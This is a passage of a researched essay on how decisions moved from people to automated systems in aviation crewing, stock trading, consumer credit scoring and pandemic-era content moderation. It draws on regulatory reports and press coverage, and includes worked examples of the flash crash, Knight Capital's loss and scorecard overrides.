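- A pilot can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. But if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on a mask.
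- In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- In another scenario, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back.
- Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, about as long as the solo period itself.

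Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that the plan is dangerous. They could not assess how well the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. They also expected no savings for airlines unless regulators increased the hours a crew may fly, so the commercial case is less obvious than either side tends to assume.

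Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that EASA had already postponed its decision by three years. After it received the study, EASA said that new cockpit technology must first be shown to benefit normal two-pilot flying. It thinks a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and lightens their work might make new arrangements possible in the longer term.

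Justified learning should proceed this way, with evidence first and a smaller crew only if the evidence supports it. The same process could also prepare a gradual handover. Once pilots have worked for ten years beside a system that watches them and checks their decisions, removing one of them will look like a much smaller step than it does today. Much depends on whether EASA compares the smaller crew with two pilots in a present-day cockpit or with two pilots who already rely on the new system.

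The pilot unions consider the matter unresolved. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reprints a union statement that welcomes the study as a validation of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict". The American union ALPA warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, controllers and engineers. The flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson argues in the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that one pilot means "no backup", and calls the proposals cost-cutting.

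In September 2026 the FAA moved in the opposite direction for much smaller aircraft, withdrawing exemptions that had let a single pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. It cited widespread noncompliance and a higher accident rate for some of the jets when flown by one pilot, as Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*. By October it was open to restoring the exemptions with extra training and perhaps changes to the aircraft. The episode shows that a reduction in crew size need not be permanent, at least where accidents are tracked.

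### How much of this crept

Crew reduction does not meet the test for creeping change set out at the beginning, mainly because so many people openly decided on it. Removing one of three crew members was also not a small step. Crew reduction comes closer to meeting the remaining condition, that people judge each step against the last, because the FAA compared each cockpit with earlier ones and pilots trusted the crew size they knew.

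The unions' position has changed too. In 1981 ALPA wanted three people in the cockpit of new airliners, and today it leads a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. The union may simply have come to see two pilots as normal. It may also have learned from four decades of flying with two-pilot crews, and it had conceded in 1981 that a third person might one day be unnecessary. Every step that led to the change is on record, but the change is compatible with both explanations.

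The decline of hand-flying looks more like gradual change. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on for one more approach breaks no rule and prompts no hearing. The lone night controller in Zurich is a similar case, although the cause there was a staffing habit rather than a machine. In both cases, the number of people officially responsible stayed the same while their actual work changed.

Aviation is also an industry where gradual change should be unusually hard to hide. Regulators must approve each aircraft, pilots can strike, and investigators publish their findings after a crash. Both sides in 1981 also accepted safety as the measure, so three outsiders could settle the argument. Open decisions made under these conditions are weak evidence about how banks or social media companies, whose mistakes attract less attention, make theirs. The quieter changes in aviation are more informative because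 they happened despite this scrutiny.

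## Stock trading, from the exchange floor to algorithms

Stock exchanges first used machines to carry orders to human traders. Nobody had much reason to object to this, whereas airlines had to argue for each person they removed from the cockpit.

When a pension fund's managers decide to sell a million shares, a broker still has to decide when, where, and at what price to sell them. Traders who buy and sell on their own account make those decisions too, and also decide what to hold. Algorithms now do the jobs of both the broker and these traders.

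### Carrying orders to the floor

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a trader called a specialist ran the auction in each stock, matching buyers with sellers and sometimes trading with their own money. Specialists, floor brokers and floor traders owned the exchange. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, they favoured new technology as long as it did not undermine existing arrangements. They welcomed automatic reporting of trades in 1966, and the improvements of the 1970s all protected the specialist. From 1976, for instance, a routing system sent small orders electronically to the specialist's post, where a person still completed the trade. The owners kept people in this role at least as much to protect their own income as on principle.

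Nasdaq dealers quoted prices on screens instead of meeting on a floor. Nasdaq introduced electronic execution in 1984, but only for orders under 1,000 shares in 25 stocks.

Electronic routing also made program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a whole basket of stocks at once, practical. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more stock-index futures (contracts that track the whole market) as prices fell. This could protect one fund, but when many funds did it together, their selling pushed prices down and triggered more selling. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and economists still dispute how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused.

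Keith and Grody's *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* says the NYSE's systems withstood the flood of orders "with some creaks and groans". On Nasdaq, many dealers stopped answering their phones. The SEC Historical Society notes that Nasdaq became a fully automated market only after this crash. Part of the case for automatic execution was therefore that dealers had failed to do their job when customers most needed them.

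### The machine that typed

Thomas Peterffy, a Hungarian-born programmer who became one of the founders of electronic trading, began trying to bring computers into the market in the 1970s. He first carried binders of printouts onto the trading floor. His engineers later built early tablet computers, one of which caught fire on the floor.

In 1987, Peterffy found a way to trade on Nasdaq without people entering the orders. Nasdaq's customers typed their orders into a terminal, so his team cut into the terminal's wiring and connected it to their own computer, which began trading by itself. A senior Nasdaq official came to the office because of the volume of trades. In *'We Built A Robot That Types'* (Kestenbaum, 2015), Peterffy recalls that the official looked at the single terminal and ruled that orders had to come through the keyboard. Peterffy had a week to comply. His engineers built a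 machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys, and on busy days it sounded like a machine gun, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down* (2012).

Both accounts rest on Peterffy's own memory. If they are right, the typing machine complied with the keyboard rule without a person doing the typing. The rule had kept people in charge of orders only because nothing else could type, and whoever wrote it may have cared only about tampering with equipment.

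The rule changed after the practice had, when exchanges started letting customers connect their computers directly in the 1990s. The shift was hardly gradual or hidden, though. Peterffy eliminated human typing in one step, and a Nasdaq official had seen the equipment.

### Rules that rewarded speed

Two American rule changes then made human traders much less competitive. In 2001, US exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. A dealer who had earned at least $6.25 from buying and selling 100 shares, a sixteenth of a dollar per share, might now earn as little as $1. Making a living at that margin required far more trades than a person could handle.

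The second change was Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, adopted in 2005 and phased in during 2007. It generally stops a market from filling an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. But it protects only prices that a computer can accept immediately, so other markets could ignore a better price from a floor trader who needed several seconds to respond to an order.

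The NYSE expanded its own automatic trading in the same years. According to the SEC, the exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from about 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, while the average time to fill a small order fell from ten seconds to less than one.

The SEC decided openly, after public comment, which prices deserved protection. It debated competition and fairness to investors, but not whether a person should make the trade. Competition drove much of the remaining shift to automation, because a firm that waited for someone to type an order would usually miss the best price.

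### How much machines trade now

Estimates of how much trading is automated depend heavily on what people count. Miller and Shorter (2016) told the US Congress in *High Frequency Trading* that high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, has no universal or legal definition. A European study of 100 stocks in May 2013 put its share at 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

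*How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025) estimates that high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers account for close to 45% of U.S. share volume. O'Connor works for Liquidnet, a broker. Because the estimate sorts trading by type of firm, it leaves out the algorithms that brokers use to carry out orders for pension funds and other investors, so the total for all algorithms should be well above 45%. Algorithms probably account for an even higher share of orders placed, because fast traders cancel most of their orders before anyone accepts them.

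India's National Stock Exchange publishes a more direct measure, the proportion of trading done by algorithms. Algorithms accounted for about 54% of share trading by value at the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Trading with machine*, and NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over* gives 57% for April. People still did most share trading by value until 2023–24, although algorithms had dominated derivatives trading for most of a decade.

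Mampatta's *On the way out?* reports that Indian brokers' dealers handled over 60% of share turnover in the year to March 2015 and about 25% in the year to March 2026. Some of that business went to algorithms, but some went to customers who now place their own orders on their phones, so a smaller role for brokers does not always mean that machines decide more.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Dow fell nearly a thousand points within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint reconstruction of the events that September. It is one of the reports collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

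It traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. The investor could have sold them as one block or managed the sale manually. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the investor chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, which combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

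| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | Those traders start selling too, and the futures price drops about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price drops another 1.7%. |
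| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers automatically halt trading for five seconds. Futures prices then begin to recover. |
| About 2:46 | The NYSE slows trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture. |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble, recently at about $60, trades at $39.37. |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture, recently at about $40, trades at one cent. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

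The algorithm sold more when trading volume was high, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more selling. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000 a minute, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared.

The NYSE's response shows how hard it had become to return a decision to people. Its slow mode paused automatic trading in a stock so that floor traders could find buyers. But according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, orders were redirected to other markets, where prices kept falling. CME Group had an interest in pointing out that its own market had already turned upward, but its timings do show that one exchange could not slow a stock down while a dozen others traded it at full speed.

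Researchers have disagreed about the role of fast traders in the crash. *The Flash Crash* concluded that they did not cause it, because they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. They may still have made the fall steeper by competing with the original seller for the few remaining buyers. In 2015 the US government sought to extradite a trader from Britain whose activities it said had helped trigger the crash.

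### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a copying mistake (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight was preparing its order-routing program for a new NYSE service. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function split a customer's order into small pieces and sent them out until it had filled the order. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without retesting the function. The new code reused the switch that had once activated the old function.

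When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It kept sending out pieces of each order because it never recorded that the order was complete. In 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and lost an average of $10 million a minute. It ended up with billions of dollars of shares it did not want.

Knight's staff were supposed to monitor its trading. Its systems had sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the company had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and could not stop the orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that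 were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

Knight's staff were on the loop, with the authority to stop the trading, but they lacked the information they needed to do so and had very little time, because the firm was losing $10 million a minute.

### Limits set in advance

In November 2010, after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a market access rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders beyond a preset credit or capital limit, before they reach the market. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. *Equity trading in the 21st century*, a study Knight had commissioned, supported the SEC's proposal for such controls. In an early case under the rule, the SEC found that Knight had broken it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

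The SEC objected that Knight's monitoring "relied entirely on human monitoring", not that a machine had traded without a person's approval. In a business this fast, the regulator saw relying on an attentive person as the defect, to be fixed with an automatic block.

In June 2010, US exchanges began testing a safeguard that paused trading in individual stocks after sudden price moves. From 2013, price bands replaced these pauses. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

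These rules accept that machines make the trades. People set the limits beforehand, answer for the trades afterwards, and can shut the system down. Even halting trading is now mostly automatic, since no official has to decide that a stock has fallen too far. People set the 5% band, which a committee can debate for months. This gives them real control over the worst outcomes, but no say in ordinary trades within the band.

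### Did anyone miss the traders?

Investors gained a good deal from automation. Peterffy told Kestenbaum that it had made trading "much, much cheaper for everyone", and the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions. Automation was not the only cause, because the switch to cents would have narrowed dealers' margins anyway. Costs can also rise again. In the first eight months of 2025, the average gap between buying and selling prices was 50% wider than a year earlier, according to O'Connor, in a volatile market that suited high-frequency firms.

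The main objection to algorithmic trading is that it can make bad days worse. The same SEC report notes studies in which some algorithmic trading worsened periods of stress, and Knight's loss shows how quickly a small mistake can grow. But markets also broke down when people did the trading. The 1987 crash was far deeper than the 2010 crash, and prices did not recover within half an hour.

Peterffy himself wants regulation to slow trading down because, he says, saving three milliseconds on an order has "absolutely no social value". He is objecting to an expensive race between machines, and his objection would apply even if people had never done the trading.

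When the pandemic closed the NYSE floor on 23 March 2020, trading continued electronically. Market participants wondered whether the exchange was losing business to its rivals, and SIFMA (2020), the securities industry's trade association, set out to answer that question. In India, some older clients with large portfolios still like to speak to a dealer before trading, Mampatta reports, and many brokers now charge extra for phone orders. One in five Indian brokers in a February 2026 survey had no plans to adopt algorithmic trading, according to Informist's *More stockbrokers moving to algo trade, says Association of NSE Members* (2026).

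People may have accepted automated trading easily because they had never much cared who made a trade. Someone selling shares wants a good price and has usually never met the buyer. If that is the reason, the norm that humans should make the decisions was weak in stock trading from the start, and we can infer little from its disappearance about decisions where people care who is judging them.

People are still responsible for the machines. In October 2026, after turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices on India's National Stock Exchange, the exchange's chief, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed the algorithms. Lai (2026) reports in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* that Chauhan said traders should retrain them instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. Retraining the algorithms or changing the auction would not put people back in charge of setting the price.

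## Consumer credit, from the loan officer to the score

People who apply for a loan usually care who makes the decision, unlike most people selling shares. In American consumer lending, credit scores have replaced much of loan officers' judgment. Bank regulators also set out in writing how banks should account for departures from a score, so lending shows more clearly than flying or trading how the burden of justification can shift to people who override an automated system.

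### How a scorecard decides

A scorecard assigns points to various facts about an applicant and adds up the points. To build one, a bank collects records of past customers and sorts them into good and bad accounts. The FDIC manual describes a normal sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Analysts may start with hundreds of characteristics, such as time at the present address, and keep the few that best separate good accounts from bad. They then use statistics to decide how many points each answer earns.

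In this invented scorecard, the bank lends to anyone with at least 200 points.

| Characteristic | Points for each answer | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Time at present address | Under 2 years: 25; 2 to 5 years: 35; over 5 years: 45 | 25 |
| Time with current employer | Under 1 year: 20; 1 to 4 years: 35; 5 years or more: 50 | 50 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 10; one: 45; none: 85 | 85 |
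| Share of credit card limit in use | Over 60%: 10; 30% to 60%: 35; under 30%: 60 | 35 |
| Total | | 195 |

The bank refuses this applicant. If she applies again once she has lived at the same address for two years, she will score 205 and get the loan, even if her finances haven't changed.

Suppose that at 200 points the bank expects 60 good accounts for every bad one, and that every 20 points doubles those odds:

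good accounts per bad account = 60 × 2^((score − 200)/20)

At 195 points, the odds of repayment are about 50 to 1. Out of 1,000 applicants with this score, about 19 would turn out badly, compared with 16 out of 1,000 at the cut-off. The bank turns away all 1,000, though about 980 of them would have repaid. Any cut-off turns away people just below it who would have repaid, and so does a loan officer with a private idea of acceptable risk, though less visibly.

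The 60-to-1 figure comes from *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. In its example, the odds at 200 points later fall to 30 to 1 because borrowers in general have become riskier. The scorecard still ranks people correctly, so the OCC would consider it valid. On the invented scale above, the bank would have to raise its cut-off to 220 to get the old odds back. Its managers would then refuse everyone who scores from 200 to 219 by changing one number, without looking at any of their applications.

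Scorecard builders also have to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved. The FDIC manual says that lending to them just to improve a model would cost too much. According to BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, some large lenders did so anyway, briefly approving everyone and giving low credit limits to those they would normally have refused.

### How scoring spread

The OCC reported in 1997 that credit scoring was more than 50 years old, so the first models date from the 1940s or earlier. By 1997, banks used scores for every kind of retail credit, including credit cards, instalment loans, mortgages and small business loans. In 2007, the FDIC described underwriting by human judgment as less popular than it had been. It was still used at banks that could not or would not pay for an automated system, and for very small portfolios, perhaps made up of a bank's traditional customers.

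Part of this spread fits Volokh's point that a first step makes the next one easier. Banks entering a new market often used an existing scorecard until they could build a better one. The OCC accepted this as a second-best approach if the bank checked the results soon afterwards, for example within three months. But its examiners had found banks using scorecards on products, customers and regions that nobody had tested them on. The OCC warned, for instance, against using a model built for business loans under $250,000 to judge applicants for $1 million loans.

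Lending against a home also requires judging what the property is worth, and software began to take over that task too. The FDIC manual attributes simpler appraisals to competition, cost pressure and better technology. The FDIC still expected banks to value the property more thoroughly when a loan was riskier.

Scores also took over some of the doubtful cases, where a person's judgment might seem most useful. Many banks buy a general score from a credit bureau and also build their own. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a 2021 handbook for examiners, illustrates the benefit of using both with 2,500 imaginary borrowers. A cut-off on the bank's own score accepts 1,500 of them, of whom 5.7% fall behind on payments. If the bank then uses the bureau's score to swap some of the worst of these for better applicants just below the cut-off, the rate falls to 5.1%, with no fewer loans. A loan officer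 might have spotted the same people by reading their files, but using the second score costs almost nothing.

According to an undated BankersOnline article, consumer and fair-lending advocates objected that scoring might perpetuate past discrimination and be too rigid for people on low incomes to qualify. Some bank staff resisted in practice, whether or not they meant to, by regularly deciding against the score. OCC examiners were still finding excessive overrides, among other problems, in 1997.

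### What the law allowed a scorecard to do

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in the 1970s, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, classifies any system for evaluating credit applicants as "judgmental" unless it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound".

The difference matters mainly for age. The Federal Reserve (2010) explained in testimony that lenders may not use a scoring system that considers race, color, religion, national origin or sex, but may use a statistically sound one that considers age directly. The OCC adds that such a system must not treat people aged 62 or older less favorably because of their age. In a judgmental system, a loan officer may consider age only to interpret something else about the applicant, such as a short time in a job.

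This endorsement of scoring was narrower than it may look. A BankersOnline article on the regulation's history says its drafters defined credit scoring specifically to govern the treatment of age, at a time when the science of scoring was fairly new. A scorecard that ignores age doesn't have to meet the statistical test.

The definition did allow a machine to decide alone. In the text that Lexaris reproduces, a credit scoring system evaluates applicants "mechanically" and determines whether they are creditworthy "alone or in conjunction with" other information. The OCC's 1997 guidance likewise mentions in passing that a bank may use a score as one factor among several or as the only one. It describes regular testing of the model as particularly critical when the score is the only factor, but does not call for a person to review the decision.

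Regulators openly decided how scorecards should treat age and other protected characteristics. The texts they issued, like the SEC's rules on share trading, do not cover whether a person should make the decision. But the OCC did list consistent treatment of applicants and better compliance with anti-discrimination law among the advantages of scoring. A bank that reduced its officers' discretion could therefore say, with its regulator's support, that it was also reducing the opportunity for prejudice.

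### Explaining an override

If an officer approves the applicant with 195 points anyway, that is a low-side override. Refusing someone who scored above the cut-off is a high-side override. The OCC measures each as a share of the applicants on that side of the cut-off. If 1,000 people score below it and officers approve 60 of them, the low-side rate is 6%.

The 1997 guidance sorts overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special bank rule, an informational override relies on something the scorecard doesn't cover, such as large deposits, and an intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to report every override by reason and check how the loans performed. Banks typically also track overrides by the analyst who approved the credit, according to the 2021 handbook, but such a report leaves out any analyst who never departs from the score.

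The handbook also suggests a demanding test for low-side overrides, which are loans approved despite a score below the cut-off. Overrides just below the cut-off should in theory do better than loans just above it, presumably because someone found a good reason to make them. In the handbook's sample figures, approvals drop sharply below a score of 650. Of the approved loans scoring 625 to 649, 8% went bad, compared with 5% of those scoring 650 to 674, so the overrides failed the test.

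That test makes sense for a bank's profits, but it can hide good judgment. Suppose 12% of everyone scoring 625 to 649 would have defaulted. Officers who picked a group with an 8% default rate would have improved on the score's prediction and still failed the test. A high-side override is even harder to defend, because the bank never made the loan and can't know whether the applicant would have defaulted. The OCC still wanted banks to phase out, as soon as possible, overrides "not demonstrated to be effective."

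Some banks reserve a band of scores for human judgment. In the OCC's example, an analyst reviews every applicant who scores between 190 and 210. Banks commonly left these cases out of their override figures because they had asked a person to decide them. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended measuring overrides from the top of the band. It had a sensible reason, since it wanted to learn how well the scorecard worked for marginal applicants. But under this method, approving an applicant with 195 points counted as an override and refusing her did not, even though the bank had left the decision to the analyst.

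This guidance sets no numerical limit on overrides. In 1997 the OCC told banks to set their own maximum rates, and noted that the manual sold with a scorecard would suggest a reasonable level. But in an undated answer to a reader's question, BankersOnline reported "the word on the street" that OCC examiners looked for possible discrimination once overrides passed 10%, though it added that the examination procedures contained no such rule. An unwritten limit could still have discouraged overrides, since a cautious manager would probably try to stay well below it.

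Discrimination law gave banks another reason to follow the score. The OCC reasoned that if scores alone decide, two applicants with different scores are not in the same situation, so the bank may treat them differently. Once officers make exceptions, examiners can ask why a white applicant with 195 points got a loan and a Black applicant with 196 did not, so the OCC's examiners paid particular attention to overrides. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes a speaker who also warned about uneven treatment but thought overrides acceptable "on a fair and equal basis".

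This is a good reason to watch officers closely, but doing so does not remove human discretion. Staff can also influence a score before the computer calculates it, and an override report would not show this. The OCC warned that a bank could discriminate by helping one applicant improve their qualifications and not another, or by describing an applicant's credit information subjectively.

Overrides also help make later overrides unnecessary. The 2021 handbook treats them as a sign that a model may lack important information, and says managers can adjust the model so that officers override it less. For instance, if officers keep overriding the model to approve people with large deposits, the bank can add deposits to the scorecard. The override rate would then fall because the officers' judgment had improved the model, though the officers would also have less to do.

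The OCC, like the FDIC later, expected lenders to move from loan officers' judgment to automated scoring, but not back. It tolerated extra overrides during the transition. When a scorecard stopped working well, the OCC's suggestions included doing nothing for a while, but not returning the decisions to loan officers.

In April 2026 federal regulators withdrew the 1997 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces it and several later documents with broader principles, and says that banks will not be criticized for failing to follow them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that regulators may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021) handbook, which also covers overrides, was still on its website around the beginning of August. Banks now have more freedom to let officers override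 a score. If they still require officers to explain their overrides, the habit will have continued after regulators withdrew part of the guidance behind it.

### Bias in the score and bias around it

Past discrimination could plausibly affect a scorecard, as the advocates fear. When analysts guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, they may assume that most would have defaulted. If prejudiced officers rejected some of those people unfairly, the scorecard can then treat the unfair rejections as bad debts. A scorecard can also use a stand-in for a forbidden characteristic. The OCC gives the example of a separate scorecard for people whose main language is Spanish, which could stand in for national origin.

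Finding such bias requires comparing people with the same score. If members of one group repay more often than others who also scored 195, the score underrates them. Unequal refusals are a different kind of evidence. Rouzer (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that lenders in 2023 denied mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Rouzer's organization, the National Consumer Law Center, represents plaintiffs in the lawsuit, and the figures come from a New York state report. If the figures are right, something other than the score caused at least part of the gap, possibly including the people and rules around the score.

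Until 2026, Regulation B also let people challenge a scorecard for its effects. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender could break the law by using a rule that treated everyone alike but hurt a protected group, if the rule had no adequate business justification. The OCC's old guidance accepted a factor as justified if it was statistically linked to repayment and had an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. A predictive pattern that no one could explain would have met only the first condition.

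On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed this test from Regulation B, which now states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The rule took effect in July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

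Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex. An officer can do so by overriding a score, but a scorecard applied identically to everyone usually doesn't, unless its designers included a forbidden characteristic or a stand-in for one. If courts uphold the new rule, Regulation B will therefore restrict officers' overrides more than the scores themselves. The separate Fair Housing Act still applies to home loans.

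### Reasons for a refusal

American lenders have to notify applicants they refuse, who are entitled to know the reasons. A bank that uses a simple scorecard can find the reasons by looking at where the applicant scored below the maximum. The applicant with 195 points fell 25 short for using too much of her credit card limit and 20 short for moving recently, so she can pay down the card and apply again.

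A machine-learning model may combine facts in ways that make a denial harder to explain. For example, it might lower an applicant's score for a recent move only if the applicant also uses more than 30% of their credit limit. An applicant denied because of this combination would have got the loan if either fact had been different, so a bank that names only one of them gives a misleading explanation. The OCC's 2021 handbook warned examiners about the "black-box nature" of some AI models used in lending.

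The CFPB issued guidance on refusals by complex algorithms in 2022 and withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a second withdrawn document, on how to use the sample forms for refusal notices. The withdrawals removed the bureau's explanation of the duty but left the duty in place, and the bureau's page on Regulation B still lists notices of refusal among the subjects covered. A separate rule of May 2026 dropped the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect on small business loans, which will make patterns in those reasons harder for outsiders to see.

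The April 2026 guidance on models covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them. A bank that let an AI agent judge applications would still have to explain its refusals. American law requires this however the lender reached the decision, so a bank can comply without anyone having read the application. European data-protection law goes further in some cases. The EU's highest court held in SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

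## Content moderation before, during and after the pandemic

Banks took decades to move from loan officers to credit scores, but Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took only days in March 2020 to give their software much more power to remove posts, because the pandemic had sent their human moderators home. All three warned that this would cause more mistakes, and YouTube called its change temporary. People could therefore be expected to get these decisions back once the reason for delegating them had gone.

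### Flagging and deciding

Before a post is removed, a person or program flags it, and then a person or program decides whether it breaks the rules. Before the pandemic, YouTube did most of its flagging with classifiers, which are programs trained on material people had already judged. Users and outside organisations flagged videos too. YouTube says it expanded its use of machine learning in 2017 to find suspect videos and send them to human reviewers. In the second quarter of 2019, its systems were the first to flag over 87% of the 9 million videos it removed. YouTube trusted these systems most with spam and adult content, where one example often looks like another, and thought hate speech needed human review because so much depends on context.

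Every quarter, the reviewers cleared millions of videos that the classifiers had flagged, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). If they cleared 3 million in a quarter when they removed 7.8 million, for example, they were rejecting more than 25% of the classifiers' flags.

Software already had a larger role elsewhere. YouTube initially reported removing 228 million comments in early 2019, 99.3% of them flagged automatically, though it later revised the total (Google, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*). That October, Twitter told shareholders that half of the abusive tweets it took down were being removed by automated tools before any user reported them (Newcomb, 2019, *Twitter Says A.I. Is Now Removing Over Half of Its Abusive Tweets*). Technology companies had been saying for years that they wanted computers to do more of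 this work (Spokane Public Radio, 2020, *Facebook YouTube warn of more mistakes as machines replace moderators*).

### Sending the moderators home

The three companies issued their warnings on the same Monday in March, according to the World Economic Forum's *Social media giants warn of AI content moderation errors* (2020). Many moderators could not easily work from home. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* lists obstacles including equipment, users' privacy, and the risk that contractors would watch disturbing videos without proper support, in homes they might share with children.

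YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. Google conceded in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that these systems were "not always as accurate or granular" as human reviewers. Facebook said it expected "to make more mistakes".

Twitter and YouTube limited the penalties their software could impose without human review. WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) reported that Twitter promised not to suspend any account permanently based on its automated systems alone. YouTube stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. YouTube closes a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. Facebook, by contrast, said its automated systems would disable accounts as well as remove posts.

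The companies began this change openly, in one large step on a known date, and explained why. Any creeping normalization must have happened afterwards.

### YouTube's record quarter

YouTube published the most useful figures on what followed. The table combines its totals, as Tubefilter reported them at the time, with figures for a later quarter, which Google displayed in early 2025.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated as a share of removals |
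|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| Later quarter, shown in early 2025 | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% | 0.5% |

The appeal figures for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and those for the later quarter from Google's *Appeals*. YouTube said removals had more than doubled from one quarter to the next, but these totals show a rise of 87%. Removals were only 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

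The appeals are better evidence of mistakes. People review them, so each reinstatement means a person reversed a removal. Between the first and second quarters, appeals rose by about 159,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000, so successful appeals account for about three-quarters of the increase in appeals.

These figures are not enough to work out the full error rate. At least 1.4% of the removals were wrong, if the reviewers judged the appeals correctly. The rate could be as high as 50% only if creators who didn't appeal had been wronged as often as those who did, which is unlikely, since spammers rarely have valid grounds for appeal. But YouTube had stopped giving strikes for most unreviewed removals, so creators had less reason to appeal, and some mistakes probably went unchallenged.

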